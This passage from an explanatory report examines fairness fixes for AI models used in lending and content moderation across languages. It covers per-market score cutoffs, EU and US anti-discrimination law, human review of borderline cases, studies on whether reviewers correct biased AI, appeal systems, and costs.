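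A separate cutoff for each market works when the model's scores are off by about the same amount for everyone in that market. It can't improve the model's ranking of applicants there or make noisy scores more informative. The size of the adjustment is also an estimate, so a company that bases it on 50 cases may be correcting for random variation.

### When separate cutoffs may be unlawful

A cutoff for all loans made in Nigeria is based on where the company lends, and the cost of collecting a debt differs between countries. The legal risk is greater when a lender uses different cutoffs for people in the same country, such as when a German lender finds that its model underrates applicants with Turkish names and lowers the cutoff for them.

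*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that under EU law, a decision that explicitly uses a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, is direct discrimination even if the company meant no harm. A stricter cutoff for applications not written in German could be indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage, even though it doesn't mention ethnicity. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), EU courts have no fixed percentage for how large the disadvantage must be, so the lender can't program a legal limit into its system.

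EU law allows some preference for under-represented groups, but *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) notes that the people compared must otherwise be in a similar position and that the preference can't be automatic. Software that lowers the cutoff for everyone with a Turkish name applies an automatic preference. *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) makes a similar objection to hiring systems.

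The lender could reply that it is correcting a measured error, not granting a preference. That argument is reasonable, since the ban on indirect discrimination requires companies to take some steps to prevent such discrimination. But most case law on preferences concerns gender, so the lender would be taking a risk. Replacing names with neutral codes before the model reads the files would be safer, because it treats everyone the same way.

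The American ban on credit discrimination has an exception for special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the effects test, also changed the provisions on these programs. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, states including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules. A policy that satisfies the federal agency may therefore still be unlawful in some states.

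### Sending doubtful cases to people

The company can have someone who knows the language review cases that score close to the cutoff, instead of moving the cutoff. For example, a Yoruba-speaking loan officer would review every Lagos application that scores between 60 and 75, and the model would decide the rest.

Sending only the model's unsure decisions to human reviewers fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it misjudges 100 comments in Moroccan Arabic and is unsure about only 40 of them. Even perfect reviewers would leave the other 60 errors in place. The football joke could easily be one of them, because "I'll kill you" looks like a clear threat. The Korean moderation system had the same weakness whenever its three copies of GPT-4o agreed on a wrong answer.

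The company should check in each language whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies. If it is right about only 80% of the Moroccan comments for which it reports 95% confidence, reviewers need to see more of those comments. They should also see a random sample of confident decisions from every market, and all cases of the kinds the model got wrong in testing, however confident it is.

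### Whether reviewers correct the model

Human reviewers reject some AI recommendations, but they are poor at removing bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some participants had no AI, some had a system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

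Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, but favoured men when they used the discriminatory system. They were not very obedient, since they chose the applicant with a much better grade only about 55% of the time. They overrode the system partly to suit their own preferences. The fair system removed gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right.

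A hiring experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect. In 1,526 rounds, 528 people chose from matched résumés whose names and affiliations suggested different racial groups. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. Real reviewers might resist it more when one applicant is obviously better.

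There is also evidence that human review can work. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu with loan evaluators and an already accurate algorithm. The evaluators corrected a small number of the algorithm's mistakes, which reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing bad loans. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped them choose which decisions to override, but disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a banker at a European savings bank the final say didn't lower the quality of AI investment advice, and that customers followed the advice more.

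A language model's reasons may be less useful to reviewers than those in Lu's experiment, because they can leave out a bias such as the one against poor English. Information that the model lacks may help reviewers more. *The Value of Man in AI Man* describes a small-business lender whose loan officers interview the borrower after the AI makes its recommendation. Such an interview would let the Lagos trader mention the fire.

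None of these experiments compared reviewers who could read an applicant's language with reviewers who couldn't. The marketplace could test its own reviewers by mixing in files with recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch in each language.

### What a usable appeal needs

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals therefore correct many mistakes, but 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they are right.

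Users in the EU can also appeal to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026. When the Centre's staff could see the disputed content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 72% of all decisions the platform hadn't sent the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Its rulings aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they carry them out, so many rulings for users may have had no effect.

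A decision took 65 days on average, which is too late for a topical football joke or a trader's seasonal sales. People must fill in the forms in one of seven languages, although the posts can be in most languages spoken in the EU. This requirement doesn't stop everyone, since Lithuania and Slovakia still ranked among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person.

A usable appeal for the Lagos trader would start with a notice she can read, listing the monthly sales and debts the model found in her file. She could then spot a wrong figure and send proof of the fire. A reviewer who reads Yoruba and has the power to approve the loan should read the original file before seeing the model's score, and answer within days. If the reviewer finds that the model misread a savings group payout, the company should look for the same mistake in other files, because most of the people affected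 won't appeal.

### Cost and speed

The figures below assume five minutes per person per case and $20 an hour. Real wages will differ widely between markets.

| Measure | Main cost | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a cutoff | Almost nothing once test results exist | Minutes |
| Adding local notes to the prompt | Local people's time, and more tokens per case | Days to weeks |
| Fine-tuning | Local labels and computing, again for each new base model | Weeks |
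| Testing 50 markets | About 8,800 hours, or $176,000 | Weeks to months |
| Reviewing 10% of a million cases a year | About 8,300 hours, or $167,000 every year | At once, if staff are available |

The company needs testing to tell whether its other spending works, but testing doesn't fix anything by itself. Human review can help people before anyone has found the cause of an error, but the company pays for it every year, at about $1.67 per case here. Somide estimates that GPT-5 would handle a thousand words of Yoruba input and a thousand of output for about three cents. If a cheap model does badly in Yoruba, the marketplace should therefore try a stronger one before hiring reviewers to correct the cheap one. It would still need some Yoruba speakers for appeals and for the next test.
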